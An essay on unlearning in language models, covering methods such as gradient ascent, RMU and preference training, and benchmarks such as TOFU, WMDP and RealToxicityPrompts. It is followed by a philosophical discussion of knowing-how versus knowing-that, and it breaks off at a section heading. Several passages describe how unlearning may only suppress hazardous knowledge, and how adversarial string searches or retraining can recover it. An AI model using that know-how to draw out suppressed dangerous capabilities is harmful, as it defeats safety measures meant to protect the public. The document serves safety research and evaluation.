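# Removing dispositions versus removing facts in language model unlearning

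## What unlearning is and what it is asked to remove

Unlearning means changing a trained language model so that it loses chosen knowledge, skills or behaviours and keeps the rest. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) based on the text so far. It writes by picking one token after another. The first demand for unlearning came from privacy law. Developers now also want to use it to remove dangerous biology and copyrighted novels from models, and to stop models from producing insults. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) accordingly defines the goal as a system that forgets "specific knowledge or behaviors".

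Researchers use much the same unlearning procedures to remove facts and dispositions, although the two differ in kind. A fact is something true that a person can state, check or get wrong, for instance that a certain author's father was a florist. An inclination to write abuse is a disposition, which is neither true nor false.

### Weights, activations and training

A model consists mainly of weights, billions of numbers that stay fixed while it runs. The model turns each token of the input text into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. Each layer uses its own weights to compute new lists from the ones it receives. These intermediate lists, which vary with the input, are called activations (also hidden states or representations). Whatever the model has learned is stored in its weights, but it affects the output only through the activations.

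Pretraining starts with random weights. The developer runs the model on a vast amount of text and computes the loss, which measures how low a probability the model assigned to each actual next token. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each weight would increase the loss, and training repeatedly moves the weights a small step the other way. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen body of text. Most unlearning methods are fine-tuning with an unusual loss.

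### Starting over, or adjusting what is there

The surest way to remove a text from a model is to train a new model without it, which researchers call exact unlearning. *Machine Unlearning in 2024* (Liu, 2024) traces early interest to Article 17 of the European Union's privacy regulation, the "right to be forgotten", which lawmakers wrote without machine learning in mind. The first methods reduced the computation needed for retraining. In SISA, the developer splits the training data into $N$ separate parts, trains one model on each and pools their predictions. When someone asks for a record to be deleted, the developer retrains only the model that saw it, using roughly $1/N$ of the computation of full retraining. The procedure also proves that the record has been removed, since the other models were never trained on it.

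This scheme suits large language models poorly because much of their ability comes from training one large network on all the data, and retraining that network for each request costs too much. Approximate unlearning instead adjusts the trained model to behave as closely as possible to the model that retraining would have produced.

The retrained model is a usable standard only if someone can say which texts to leave out of training. A private person's request may identify a handful of documents. Liu contrasts this with the association between Biden and the US presidency, which runs through so many news stories, books and casual messages that nobody could list its sources. It is also unclear which related facts, such as the colour of Biden's cat, should be removed with it. Harmful behaviour is at least as diffuse, and developers who want to unlearn it collect samples of hate speech to represent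 it.

### The usual objective

Those samples form the forget set: the texts whose effect is to go. Beside it stands a retain set, texts that keep the model's other abilities intact. Nearly every current method then minimizes some version of

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha \cdot \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\alpha$ is a number that sets how much preservation counts against forgetting. Shkabrii, Plant and Pawelczyk (2026), in *Forget What Comes Next*, attach the weight to the forget term instead, which comes to the same trade-off. Without the second term a method could succeed by wrecking the model, because a wrecked model recites nothing.

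**Gradient ascent** is the oldest and simplest forget term. Take a question $q$ with an answer $a$ made of tokens $a_1, a_2, \dots$ and call the pair $x$. With weights $w$, the ordinary training loss on that answer is

$$\ell(x,w) = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i=1}^{|a|} \log P_w(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

which is the average surprise at each answer token, given the question and the tokens before it. Learning the answer means lowering this number. Gradient ascent averages it over the forget set $S_F$, calls the average $L(S_F, w)$, and steps uphill:

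$$w \leftarrow w + \eta \, \nabla_w L(S_F, w)$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. Only a sign differs from normal training. A variant called gradient difference adds the retain set $S_R$ and minimizes $-L(S_F,w) + L(S_R,w)$, which is the general objective with $\alpha = 1$.

The weakness of maximizing the loss is that it has no upper limit. As the probability of an answer token falls from 0.9 to 0.1 to 0.001, the loss rises from about 0.1 to 2.3 to 6.9. Training can therefore keep raising the loss long after the answer has become unlikely, and doing so changes weights that the model also uses for other text. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports that models often produced gibberish after two passes over the forget set. One answer, from a variant that also used a retain set, trailed off into "running running running".

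**RMU**, short for Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, leaves the output alone and goes for the activations. It comes from Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*. The steps are these:

1. Choose a layer $\ell$ and keep a frozen copy of the original model for comparison.
2. Draw a random vector $\mathbf{u}$ of length one and hold it fixed from then on. Choose a scale $c$.
3. Run the model on a forget text. For every token $t$, take the activation at layer $\ell$ and measure its squared distance from $c\mathbf{u}$:

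$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_f}\left[\frac{1}{L_f}\sum_{t \in x_f} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,\mathbf{u} \rVert_2^2\right]$$

4. Run both models on a retain text and measure how far the new activations have drifted from the old:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \mathbb{E}_{x_r}\left[\frac{1}{L_r}\sum_{t \in x_r} \lVert M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t) \rVert_2^2\right]$$

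5. Add the two with weight $\alpha$, adjust the weights of layers $\ell-2$, $\ell-1$ and $\ell$ only, and repeat.

Here $L_f$ and $L_r$ are the lengths of the two texts in tokens, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over texts.

Suppose, as a toy case, that activations have two numbers, $\mathbf{u} = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$, so the target is $c\mathbf{u} = (6, 8)$. A question about an author's father yields the activation $(1, 3)$, at squared distance 50 from the target, and one about the author's mother yields $(4, -2)$, at squared distance 104. Training moves both activations towards the target. If they reach it, the later layers receive the same input for both questions and cannot give different answers. Shkabrii and colleagues explain the method this way, using the example of a florist father and a mother who develops games. Li and colleagues add that large activations in an early layer are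 hard for later layers to process.

**Preference training** was originally developed to make models polite and helpful. In direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, the developer supplies pairs of responses to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected. Fine-tuning then raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the starting model to keep the new model close to the original. To reduce toxicity, the developer marks the abusive response as rejected. To remove a fact, the developer can use "I do not know the answer" as the preferred response. Maini and colleagues tried this and found the original DPO loss unstable, so they trained directly on such refusals, together with the retain set. Negative preference optimization (NPO) uses only the rejected responses. It lowers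 the probability of the forget text relative to the original model, and it trains more steadily than plain gradient ascent. A model can satisfy any of these losses by ranking some other answer first.

All of this dates from 2024 or before, and the field still builds on it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) surveys the literature to mid-2026 and finds that gradient-based methods dominate. In November 2026, Shkabrii and colleagues still compared their own method, PINT, against six baselines that included gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU. PINT trains the model so that its final activations on forget texts carry as little information as possible about the next token.

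### Facts: TOFU and WMDP

TOFU, a benchmark by Maini and colleagues, tests unlearning on fictitious authors. GPT-4 generated 200 of them, with 20 questions and answers about each. The researchers fine-tuned models on the full set, then used unlearning methods to remove 2, 10 or 20 authors. Because the authors are fictitious, the researchers know exactly where the model got its information, and they can make the proper comparison with a second model that was never trained on the forgotten authors.

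The comparison runs through a quantity called the truth ratio. For each question $q$,

$$R_{\text{truth}} = \frac{\text{average of } P(\text{wrong answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}} \text{ over five wrong answers}}{P(\text{reworded right answer} \mid q)^{1/\text{length}}}$$

If an invented author writes historical fiction, a wrong answer would be romance. A model that has learned the fact gives the right answer a much higher probability, so the ratio of wrong to right is small. Maini and colleagues collect these ratios for all forget questions, both from the unlearned model and from a model that never saw the invented authors, and test statistically whether the two sets differ. When only two authors had to be removed, none of their four methods produced a p-value above the usual threshold of 0.05. When more had to be removed, some methods did, but they left the model useless.

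WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, tests the removal of real knowledge. Li and colleagues commissioned 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors and neighbours of hazardous knowledge, and experts screened out anything sensitive. The model's answer is whichever of the letters A to D it makes most probable, so guessing yields 25%. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity ones, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of school and university subjects, fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%. Shkabrii and colleagues applied PINT to a far larger model, Llama-3-70B, and lowered its cybersecurity score from 53.0% to 27.6% with a loss of 0.2 points on MMLU.

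WMDP measures knowledge of facts more than competence. Li and colleagues note that a model with a high score may still be unable to combine what it has learned into the sequence of steps needed to build a weapon.

### Toxic language: RealToxicityPrompts

Maini and colleagues recognized a "behavior level" of unlearning but deliberately left it out of TOFU because they considered it part of alignment research. Other researchers had been applying the word "unlearn" to behaviour for years. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), for example, wrote in *RealToxicityPrompts* that models need to "unlearn" toxicity.

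The benchmark from Gehman and colleagues consists of 100,000 sentence openings from English web text. The model continues each opening 25 times, by up to 20 tokens each time, and Perspective API, a commercial classifier trained on comments from Wikipedia and news sites, scores every continuation from 0 to 1. The score can be read as the probability that a text is toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The two reported figures are the average, across openings, of the highest score among the 25 continuations, and the share of openings with at least one continuation scoring 0.5 or more. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, that share was 0.88 for toxic openings and 0.48 for harmless ones.

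The benchmark uses another model to judge what the model does with little or no prompting, and its questions have no right answers. When Gehman and colleagues rated 100 GPT-2 continuations themselves, they agreed with the Perspective classifier on about 80%. Such classifiers also overrate toxicity in text that mentions a minority identity and in African American English. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service, and *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) treats the shutdown as a lesson about measurement infrastructure. Old scores will be hard to reproduce, and scores from a replacement will not be comparable with them.

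Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026), in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*, have already switched to a different classifier. They are also among the few to compare both targets, unlearning dangerous knowledge and toxicity in the same four models. A loss like RMU's cut toxicity by only 2 to 3%, while one they designed for toxicity cut it by 6 to 24%. They conclude that unlearning is a family of problems. The results suggest this, but a loss can also fail because it acts on the wrong layers, whatever the target.

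### Why a lower score does not show removal

Suppression stops a fact, skill or tendency from showing but leaves what produces it in the model. Removal eliminates what produces it, so the model would have to learn the fact, skill or tendency again. The scores above do not distinguish suppression from removal, and the clearest evidence is that they fall even when the weights are unchanged.

Gehman and colleagues tried several such interventions on GPT-2. Blocking a list of swear words lowered the share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation from 0.48 to 0.43. Boosting the probability of non-toxic words lowered it to 0.39. PPLM, a method that adjusts activations during generation, lowered it to 0.17, though with only ten continuations per opening, which gave fewer chances for a toxic one. Further training on non-toxic text, which does change the weights, lowered it to 0.23.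 Turning PPLM off restores the original GPT-2 completely. Liu describes a similar intervention for facts, in which a capable model is instructed to pretend that it has never heard of Harry Potter. The model will then do badly on a Harry Potter quiz, but it could hardly pretend so well without the knowledge.

Even when a method alters the weights, a low score is weak evidence that the knowledge is gone. Chance performance on WMDP is decent evidence of ignorance in an untouched model, but unlearning interferes with how the model produces answers, so an unlearned model can score 25% whether the knowledge has been removed or is only inaccessible. A model reduced to gibberish also scores well on forgetting, which is why every benchmark pairs the forget score with a measure of what the model retains.

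Li and colleagues also tested whether the knowledge remained inside the model. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers used to predict the right answer from a model's activations, and after RMU the probes did barely better than chance. This doesn't rule out that other probes, or probes at other layers, could recover the answers. The team also ran an automated search for a string of characters that would force the model Yi-34B to answer one question from each field. The search succeeded on the original model in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500. Even so, they acknowledged that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes just three layers.

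Current surveys put this distinction at the centre. *SoK* (2025), short for "systematization of knowledge", sorts methods by whether they aim to remove or to suppress, and revisits findings that many methods meant to remove may only suppress. Shankar and colleagues use three grades: suppressed behaviour, weakened internal representations and true forgetting. No method they review achieves true forgetting, but their standard is strict, because the model must be equivalent to one retrained without the forget set. A model could permanently lose a fact and still fail this standard because it says something different in the fact's place than the retrained model would. The main benchmarks they name are TOFU, WMDP, MUSE (on books and news articles) and RWKU (on well-known people). All four concern facts or texts, so a method can pass all the standard benchmarks without ever being tested on removing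 a behaviour.

A more direct check is the relearning test, which measures how quickly the target returns when the unlearned model is trained a little further. If it returns much faster than a comparable model that never had it would learn it, unlearning did not fully remove it. Barez and colleagues list resistance to relearning among the things an evaluation should cover, and researchers working on image models were timing relearning before that. The data for the further training needs to be chosen with care, because data that contains the answers being tested would teach them to the model again.

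The definition of removal is hard to apply to toxicity because it requires eliminating whatever produces the target. For a fact, the obvious candidate is stored information, which is either still there or gone. For toxicity, it is less clear what would have to go. Knowing abusive words, being able to compose abuse, and being ready to do so uninvited are different things, and a developer might want to keep the first two, if only so that the model can recognize an insult. It is therefore an open question whether facts and behaviours are two kinds of target for unlearning or one. If they are two, a method or a test that works for facts may tell us little about behaviours. Philosophers have long argued over a related question. Gilbert Ryle held that knowing how to do something differs from knowing facts, while Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson held that it is a case of knowing facts. Toxicity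 could also be a tendency rather than any kind of knowledge. Each view suggests something about where in a model a target should be found, how readily it should return, whether leaving text out of training should prevent it, and how much removing it should affect the model's other knowledge and behaviour.

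## The case that knowing how differs in kind from knowing facts

Gilbert Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, made the classic case in a lecture to the Aristotelian Society in November 1945 and expanded it in a book four years later. He argued against the view, which he called the "intellectualist legend", that acting intelligently takes two steps. On this view, a good chess player first considers a proposition (something true or false, such as that an exposed king invites attack) and then moves accordingly, and all the intelligence lies in the first step. In *Knowing How and Knowing That*, Ryle (1946) replied that the good player does one thing in a certain manner, just as a dancer's grace lies in how she moves and not in any extra movements.

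Gilbert Ryle concluded that knowing how to do something is not definable in terms of knowing facts, a view now called anti-intellectualism. Three arguments of unequal strength support it.

### The chess player who has memorized the maxims

The sufficiency argument is the simplest:

1. If knowing how to play chess well consisted in knowing certain truths, anyone who knew those truths would know how to play well.
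2. Whatever truths we pick, someone could know them all and still play stupidly.
3. So knowing how to play well does not consist in knowing truths.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Ryle imagines a clever player who tells a stupid opponent every rule and tactical maxim he can think of. The opponent memorizes them and can recite them on demand, but still plays badly. An intellectualist may object that the opponent knows them only by rote, and would play well if he seriously considered the right maxim at the right moment. Ryle replies that a stupid player probably won't think of it then, and if by luck he does, he may not see that it applies, or how. If he is told a further truth about when to apply the maxim, he has to apply that truth too.

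Ryle also argues that, conversely, people can have a skill without knowing the relevant truths. A witty person can make jokes but has no recipe for them, and people reasoned validly before Aristotle wrote down any rules of logic. Some philosophers say such people know the rules implicitly. Ryle thinks this doesn't explain the skill, because someone could have that implicit knowledge and still perform foolishly.

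The best reply concerns the form in which a person knows a truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* gives the example of an instructor who points to a swimmer and truthfully tells a learner, "That is a way in which you could swim too". The learner now knows a true proposition about how to swim but would still sink. Intellectualists answer that the learner thinks of this way of swimming as something to watch, whereas a swimmer thinks of it practically, for instance as a set of instructions that the swimmer can carry out. If so, the stupid chess player never had the relevant knowledge in this practical form, and the second premise is false. Critics suspect that "thinks of it practically" already presupposes the know-how it was supposed to explain. Either way, intellectualists who give this reply no longer claim that the truths a manual can print and a pupil can recite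 add up to a skill, and Ryle's argument still holds against that claim.

### The pupil who accepts every premise

Ryle found a purer case in a puzzle by Lewis Carroll. A pupil understands the premises of an argument, which we can call $P$, and understands its conclusion $C$, but does not see that $C$ follows. The teacher supplies the missing link as a further truth: if $P$, then $C$. The pupil accepts it, writes it down and still does not draw the conclusion. So the teacher adds another, and the pupil's list grows:

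$$P, \qquad P \to C, \qquad \big(P \wedge (P \to C)\big) \to C, \qquad \dots$$

Giving the pupil more premises doesn't help, because the pupil can't get from premises to the conclusion. Ryle concludes that knowing a rule of inference means being able to take that step. People who know the rule show it by drawing valid conclusions and catching fallacies, whether or not they can state it.

Jason Stanley, the leading recent intellectualist, replies that a pupil who accepts "$P$" and "if $P$, then $C$" but will not conclude $C$ does not understand the word "if", and so does not really know the premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this reply relies on a disputed theory of meaning, which Stanley's co-author Timothy Williamson has criticized. The reply also concedes a good deal, because if understanding a statement includes being ready to infer things from it, then knowing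 facts already takes some know-how.

Ryle argued at the end of the lecture that someone knows a fact only if he can use it. Suppose someone can recite the distance from Oxford to Henley as part of a memorized list. Told how far Nettlebed is from Henley, he can't work out how far it is from Oxford, and he can't correct other people's bad estimates. We would say that he no longer knows the distance, or has put it somewhere he can't get at it. Ryle calls this "museum-possession" of a fact, in contrast to the "workshop-possession" that he thinks counts as knowledge.

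### The regress

Ryle's most famous argument generalizes the pupil's trouble to all intelligent action:

1. Suppose that an action is intelligent only if the agent first considers a suitable proposition, and does so intelligently.
2. Considering a proposition is itself something that people do intelligently or stupidly.
3. So to consider the first proposition intelligently, the agent must already have considered a second one intelligently, and before that a third, without end.
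4. Then nobody could ever begin to act intelligently. People do, so the supposition is false.

Ryle (1949) argues in *The Concept of Mind* that if acting intelligently always required first considering a rule, then considering that rule intelligently would require another rule, and so on without end. He compares this regress to a world in which everyone has to borrow money and nobody has any to lend. It starts at two points. A hero about to rescue a drowning man has to think of the appropriate moral maxim rather than a cooking recipe, and picking the relevant thought from thousands of irrelevant ones already takes good sense. The maxim is also general, so the hero has to fit it to the situation. Similarly, a soldier does not become a shrewd general just by endorsing all of Clausewitz's principles of strategy.

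This refutes the legend, but it does not yet show that know-how differs from knowledge of facts, because an intellectualist can drop the claim that people must consider a fact before using it. Stanley and Williamson, who revived intellectualism in 2001, identified two more premises the argument would need, and rejected both. The first is that anyone who does something is using know-how. The second is that anyone who uses knowledge of a proposition is contemplating that proposition. If both were true and know-how were knowledge of a proposition, every action would require an act of contemplation, which would require more know-how, and so on.

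They cited an example from Carl Ginet (1975) against the claim about contemplation. Ginet leaves a room by automatically turning the knob and pushing the door. He uses his knowledge that the door opens that way without formulating a proposition aloud or in his head. The usual example against the claim that all doing takes know-how comes from Ryle himself. A clown and a clumsy man both fall over, but only the clown, who falls on purpose, uses knowledge of how to tumble. The regress stops at its first step if only intentional actions draw on know-how and contemplating a fact need not be intentional, as when a driver brakes at a red light without intentionally contemplating the fact that it is red.

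In *Against intellectualism*, Noë (2005) argues that this is too easy on the intellectualist. Ginet's example shows that we don't consciously formulate a proposition at every door. We might still do it unconsciously, and that would still be something we do, unlike digestion, which merely happens inside us. The premise could therefore be true, but this gives us no reason to believe it. In *Regarding a Regress*, Cath (2013) sides with Stanley and Williamson on this point, and they seem to be right about this version of the argument.

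Noë gives a more interesting regress argument of his own. To grasp a proposition, a person must understand its concepts. If understanding a concept always required grasping further propositions, nobody could grasp a first one. So understanding some concepts must consist in something else, such as being disposed to apply "red" to things that look a certain way. Noë counts this disposition as know-how and concludes that all knowledge of facts rests on know-how. As he admits, an intellectualist can accept the disposition but deny that it is know-how. The dispute then depends on whether having an ability is the same as knowing how.

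### Knowing a fact and failing to think of it

Cath thinks the most plausible form of the regress drops contemplation and requires only that whoever uses a piece of knowledge knows how to use it. If that know-how is knowledge of another fact, the person must know how to use that fact too, and so on. Cath thinks this version also fails. Stanley answers that automatic mechanisms apply our knowledge, with no further know-how needed. He adds that Ryle needs something similar, since a person who has know-how must also get from having it to using it.

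The problem with this answer is that it leaves the interesting part of a skill to the mechanisms. Fridland's *Problems with Intellectualism* (2013) argues that Stanley's mechanisms cannot adequately explain skilled action, and that if he stops the regress by relying on knowledge that is not of facts, he has given up intellectualism. Small's *Ryle on the Explanatory Role of Knowledge How* (2017) illustrates the difficulty with Ginet's door. Someone may know that she can open it with her left hand, with her right, by kicking it near the knob, by pressing a button or by ordering a subordinate to do it. Her knowledge that each of these works does not explain why she sensibly chose one. If she chooses to turn the knob and push, she may still do it so violently that the door comes off its hinges. We could describe each way of opening the door in enough detail to leave no room for error in carrying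 it out, but she would then have vastly more ways to choose between.

Weatherson (2017) argues in *Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* that bringing knowledge to bear can be intelligent or stupid, whereas Stanley would say it can only go well or badly. Forgetting a friend's birthday, for example, is both automatic and stupid. In another example, Suzy is asked whether a party will be a success, and she stops to check whether Jack, who usually ruins parties, is in town. That is smart, but stopping to check for an alien invasion would be stupid. She need not have decided what to think about in either case.

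Weatherson then gives a case that doesn't depend on the regress argument. Bob is working on a hard puzzle about functions on the rational numbers. He knows that it often helps to restate such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers, and he would say so at once if anyone asked. But nobody asks, the idea doesn't occur to him, and he fails to solve the puzzle. Bob knows the fact but lacks the skill of calling it to mind when it matters. He resembles Ryle's stupid chess player, except that Bob is an ordinary person and his kind of lapse is common.

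A second case is the reverse of the first. Ross, an economics student, picks the right model for an exam question, but for a bad reason: he believes its assumptions about perfectly rational people are literally true. Weatherson thinks Ross shows skill in choosing the model even though he does not know it is relevant, but grants that this example is easier to dispute.

Bob's case shows only that a skill of this kind is not identical to any piece of factual knowledge, which is a narrower conclusion than Ryle's. Knowledge of facts may still often cause such skills or partly make them up, and Weatherson expects that it does, since mathematicians train by learning many facts. Weatherson also makes no claim about the phrase "knows how", which may often refer to knowledge of facts.

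Stanley charges that Ryle faces a regress of his own. Weatherson replies that skills are dispositions, which need no intermediate step to take effect. A string disposed to sound middle C, for example, does so when struck. Knowledge of a fact is also a disposition, and could in principle end a regress in the same way. But in practice people face too many possible considerations to go through them all, so they need skill to bring the right ones to mind.

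### Dispositions with many kinds of exercise

Ryle's positive account of know-how rests on the notion of a disposition. To call glass brittle is to say that it would shatter if struck, even if nobody ever strikes it. Ryle calls brittleness a single-track disposition because it shows itself in nearly the same way every time. Most of the dispositions that interest us in people show themselves in many different ways. Jane Austen needed a novel's worth of actions, words and feelings to convey her heroine's particular pride, because no single type of reaction to a single type of situation would have captured it.

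Ryle holds that know-how is a disposition that shows itself in many different ways. If a soldier hits the bull's eye, we can't tell from that shot alone whether it was luck. We look at whether his next shots land close when the wind changes or the target moves, whether he checks his breathing, and what he advises the man beside him. Similarly, someone who knows how to tie a knot shows it by tying one, but also by spotting another person's mistake, teaching a beginner, and working out from a bad result what went wrong. Ryle thinks no finite list of "if this, then that" statements would fully describe such a disposition.

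Ryle contrasts skill with habit on the same grounds. Drill produces habits, in which each performance copies the one before, while training produces skills, in which a person learns from each performance and adjusts the next. A recruit can learn to slope arms "in his sleep", but he can't read a map without thinking about it.

Ryle treats belief, like skill, as a many-track disposition. A skater may insist that the ice will hold, but if he keeps to the edge and calls his children back from the middle, he doubts it. So Ryle can't distinguish skills from knowledge of facts by saying that only skills are dispositions. On his account, they differ in what they dispose people to do and in how people acquire them.

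### Learning by degrees

The gradability argument is about how people come by them:

1. People can know how to do something in part, or better than someone else, and they learn how by degrees.
2. Nobody partly knows a single fact. A boy either knows that Sussex is an English county or he does not, and he can learn it in a moment.
3. So knowing how is not knowing a fact.

Ryle himself saw one gap, which is that the boy can have partial knowledge of the English counties if he knows some of them. An intellectualist can therefore say that know-how is knowledge of many facts, which the learner picks up one by one. Carlotta Pavese (2017) developed this reply by comparing "how" with other question words. Someone can know in part who came to the party, or know a better answer than someone else does, and what that person knows is still a set of facts. In the same way, a person might know part of the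 answer to how one makes a soufflé, or a better answer than the neighbours do.

The reply succeeds against the argument from degrees, since degrees alone don't show that know-how is anything other than knowledge of facts. It has more trouble explaining why practice is slow. A friend can give you the complete guest list in a minute by reading it out, but can't make a beginner good at chess that way. Pavese explains this by saying that the learner must master a practical way of representing the task, which takes time. Intellectualists used the same idea in the swimmer case. The gradability argument therefore has little force of its own, and depends on whether this idea works.

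### What Ryle was attacking

Several scholars think that this whole debate misreads Ryle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Problems in Contemporary Work on Knowing-How and Knowing-That* argues that recent writers have misappropriated his arguments, if not misunderstood them. According to Small, Ryle wanted to explain what makes an action intelligent and cared less about whether know-how is knowledge of propositions. He rejected the idea that behaviour has no intelligence of its own and gets it from a mental cause. He would have objected just as much to a theory in which that cause was a non-propositional inner state of know-how. Small adds that Ryle was equally keen to distinguish skill from blind habit, so he was not the kind of anti-intellectualist who thinks that skill bypasses reason.

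On this reading, Ginet's door example doesn't count against Ryle, who would agree that people act on what they know without reciting it first. Stanley's complaint then becomes that Ryle attacked a straw man, a charge Kremer (2017) takes up in *Ryle's "Intellectualist Legend" in Historical Context*. In *Bridging the Intellectualist Divide*, Navarro Reyes (2019) suggests that Stanley and Ryle are closer than they look, because both reject hidden intellectual powers detached from practice.

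The revision can go too far, because in the 1945 lecture Ryle announces that he will prove that "knowledge-how cannot be defined in terms of knowledge-that", and near the end he says he hopes he has done so. Small answers that by "knowing how" Ryle meant whatever explains the intelligence of an action, which is narrower than the phrase's ordinary English use. Whether or not Small is right, the cases of the chess player and the pupil are still persuasive.

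### Deleting statements from a model

Ryle's position implies that unlearning any number of statements would not amount to losing a skill. Suppose a developer trained a model until it could no longer produce or recognize any true sentence about how to break into a computer network. On Ryle's view, the model might still be able to break into one.

The chess player who memorizes the maxims shows that adding truths does not produce a skill, but unlearning takes truths away. A closer case is the boy in *The Concept of Mind* who learns the rules of chess by heart and at first mutters them as he plays. Later he simply makes the permitted moves and protests at forbidden ones, and by then he may have forgotten how to state the rules, though he can still play by them. Similarly, a language model that learned to program partly from textbooks could still program after a developer had made it unlearn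 them.

Ryle accepts that skills can depend on facts. He says that someone who knew little or no medical science could not be a good surgeon, though good surgery is not the same thing as medical knowledge. Deleting enough facts might therefore ruin a skill that relies on them. The developer would have to test for that separately, using practical tasks rather than a quiz. For network intrusion, testers would need to have the model write attack code, repair code that fails, adapt it to an unfamiliar system and find the mistake in someone else's attempt. They should also expect that the model may lose only part of the skill.

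## The case that knowing how is a kind of knowing facts

In *Knowing How*, Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001) argued that someone who knows how to ride a bicycle knows a fact about riding it, much as someone who knows where the bicycle is knows a fact about its location. They do not claim that the rider considers this fact before setting off, so the simplest regress argument doesn't apply to them. On their view, a model that could still break into a network after unlearning every statement about doing so would still know some facts about breaking in, in a form that sentences don't capture.

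### From grammar to an analysis

Their main argument starts from English sentences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out with examples like these:

- Mary knows where her piano is.
- Mary knows who can play her piano.
- Mary knows what to do in an emergency.
- Mary knows how to play the piano.

In the first three, a question follows the verb "knows". Mary knows where her piano is if she knows a proposition that answers the question, for instance that it stands in the hall. Few people would call knowing where a separate kind of knowledge. The argument extends the same treatment to "how":

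1. "Mary knows how to play the piano" consists of "Mary knows" and an embedded question, "how to play the piano".
2. A sentence of this form is true when the person knows a proposition that answers the question.
3. So Mary knows how to play the piano when she knows a proposition that answers the question of how to play it.

The argument is hard to dismiss because linguists had reasons unrelated to Ryle for accepting both premises. In *Practical modes of presentation* (2015), Glick rejects Stanley and Williamson's theory but grants that an opponent must dispute a premise or find a gap in the reasoning.

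Which proposition Mary knows depends on what "how to make pasta" means. It can mean how anyone might make it or how Mary herself might, and how she should make it or how she could. A complete answer would list every recipe, but someone can know how to make pasta by knowing just one. In the sense relevant here, Mary knows how to make pasta if, for some way $w$, she knows that $w$ is a way she herself could make it.

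Stanley later pointed out that we also ascribe practical knowledge using other question words. A baseball outfielder who knows how to catch a high ball also knows when to raise the glove, and does both automatically. If acting automatically showed that knowing how is not knowledge of a fact, it would show the same about knowing when. A review of Stanley's 2011 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives a similar example of a tennis player who knows what to do against an opponent's serve. A follower of Ryle can answer that practical knowing when is not knowledge of facts either, but must then exclude a good deal of what we ordinarily count as knowing facts.

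John Bengson and Marc Moffett reject the first premise. They think "how to swim" names a way of swimming, so knowing how to swim is more like knowing Paris, which people can also know partly or well. Some English phrases that look like questions do name things. In "I ate what I was given", the words after "ate" stand for some food. But phrases with an infinitive don't seem to work this way, since nobody says "I ate what to cook". We can also say that someone has always known how to swim and has never wondered how, and what a person wonders about is a question.

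Noë objects to the whole method because Ryle was asking about minds, and the way people talk may mislead us about minds. Noë's dog Pip knows how to catch a Frisbee. If that is knowledge of a proposition, then dogs grasp propositions, but cognitive scientists have not settled whether they do. Stanley and Williamson answer that we say just as readily that Pip knows he will get a treat after dinner, and Noë replies that our saying so doesn't make it true.

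Noë is right about that, but the linguistic argument still counts as evidence. We also learn about beliefs partly from how people ascribe them, and a theory that fits both the language and the psychology is better than one that fits only the psychology. How much of a problem Pip poses for intellectualists depends on how much believing a proposition requires. On Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, discussed below, it may require rather little.

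### The swimmer and the learner

The analysis so far is too weak, because the learner who believes the swimming instructor satisfies it and would still sink. Stanley and Williamson therefore add a condition. Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, quotes their analysis for the sentence "Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle", and for any person $S$ and activity $\varphi$ it comes to this:

$$
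\begin{aligned}
S \text{ knows how to } \varphi \iff\ & \text{for some contextually relevant way } w, \\
& S \text{ knows that } w \text{ is a way for } S \text{ to } \varphi, \\
& \text{and } S \text{ grasps this under a practical mode of presentation.}
\end{aligned}
$$

A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose John looks in a mirror and sees a man with his trousers on fire, but doesn't realize that the man is himself. He thinks, "That man is on fire." He jumps into the nearest pond only after he recognizes himself and thinks, "I am on fire." Stanley and Williamson (2001) used the Russellian theory of propositions, on which a proposition consists of the things it is about. John's two beliefs have the same content on this theory, because they are about the same man and the same fire. His way of thinking about the man has changed, and this explains why he acts.

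Stanley and Williamson treat swimming in the same way. The learner and the swimmer can know the same proposition about the same way of moving through water. The only difference is that the swimmer thinks of this way of moving practically. On this view, the learner might learn to swim without learning a new proposition. In his later work, Stanley follows Gottlob Frege and makes the way of thinking part of the proposition, so the swimmer knows a proposition that the learner doesn't. On both views, the swimmer has something that the instructor's sentence could not give the learner.

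Stanley also tried to do without the practical condition. When the instructor says "you could swim that way", "could" may mean after training. On his account, someone who knows how to swim knows a way she could swim now, in her present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a counterexample from Glick. Mary, a skilled swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, though her body is unchanged. She watches a recording of herself from the day before and learns that she can swim that way in her present state, but she would still drown if someone threw her into the pool. Intellectualists therefore need the practical condition or a substitute for it.

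### Does the practical condition smuggle in know-how?

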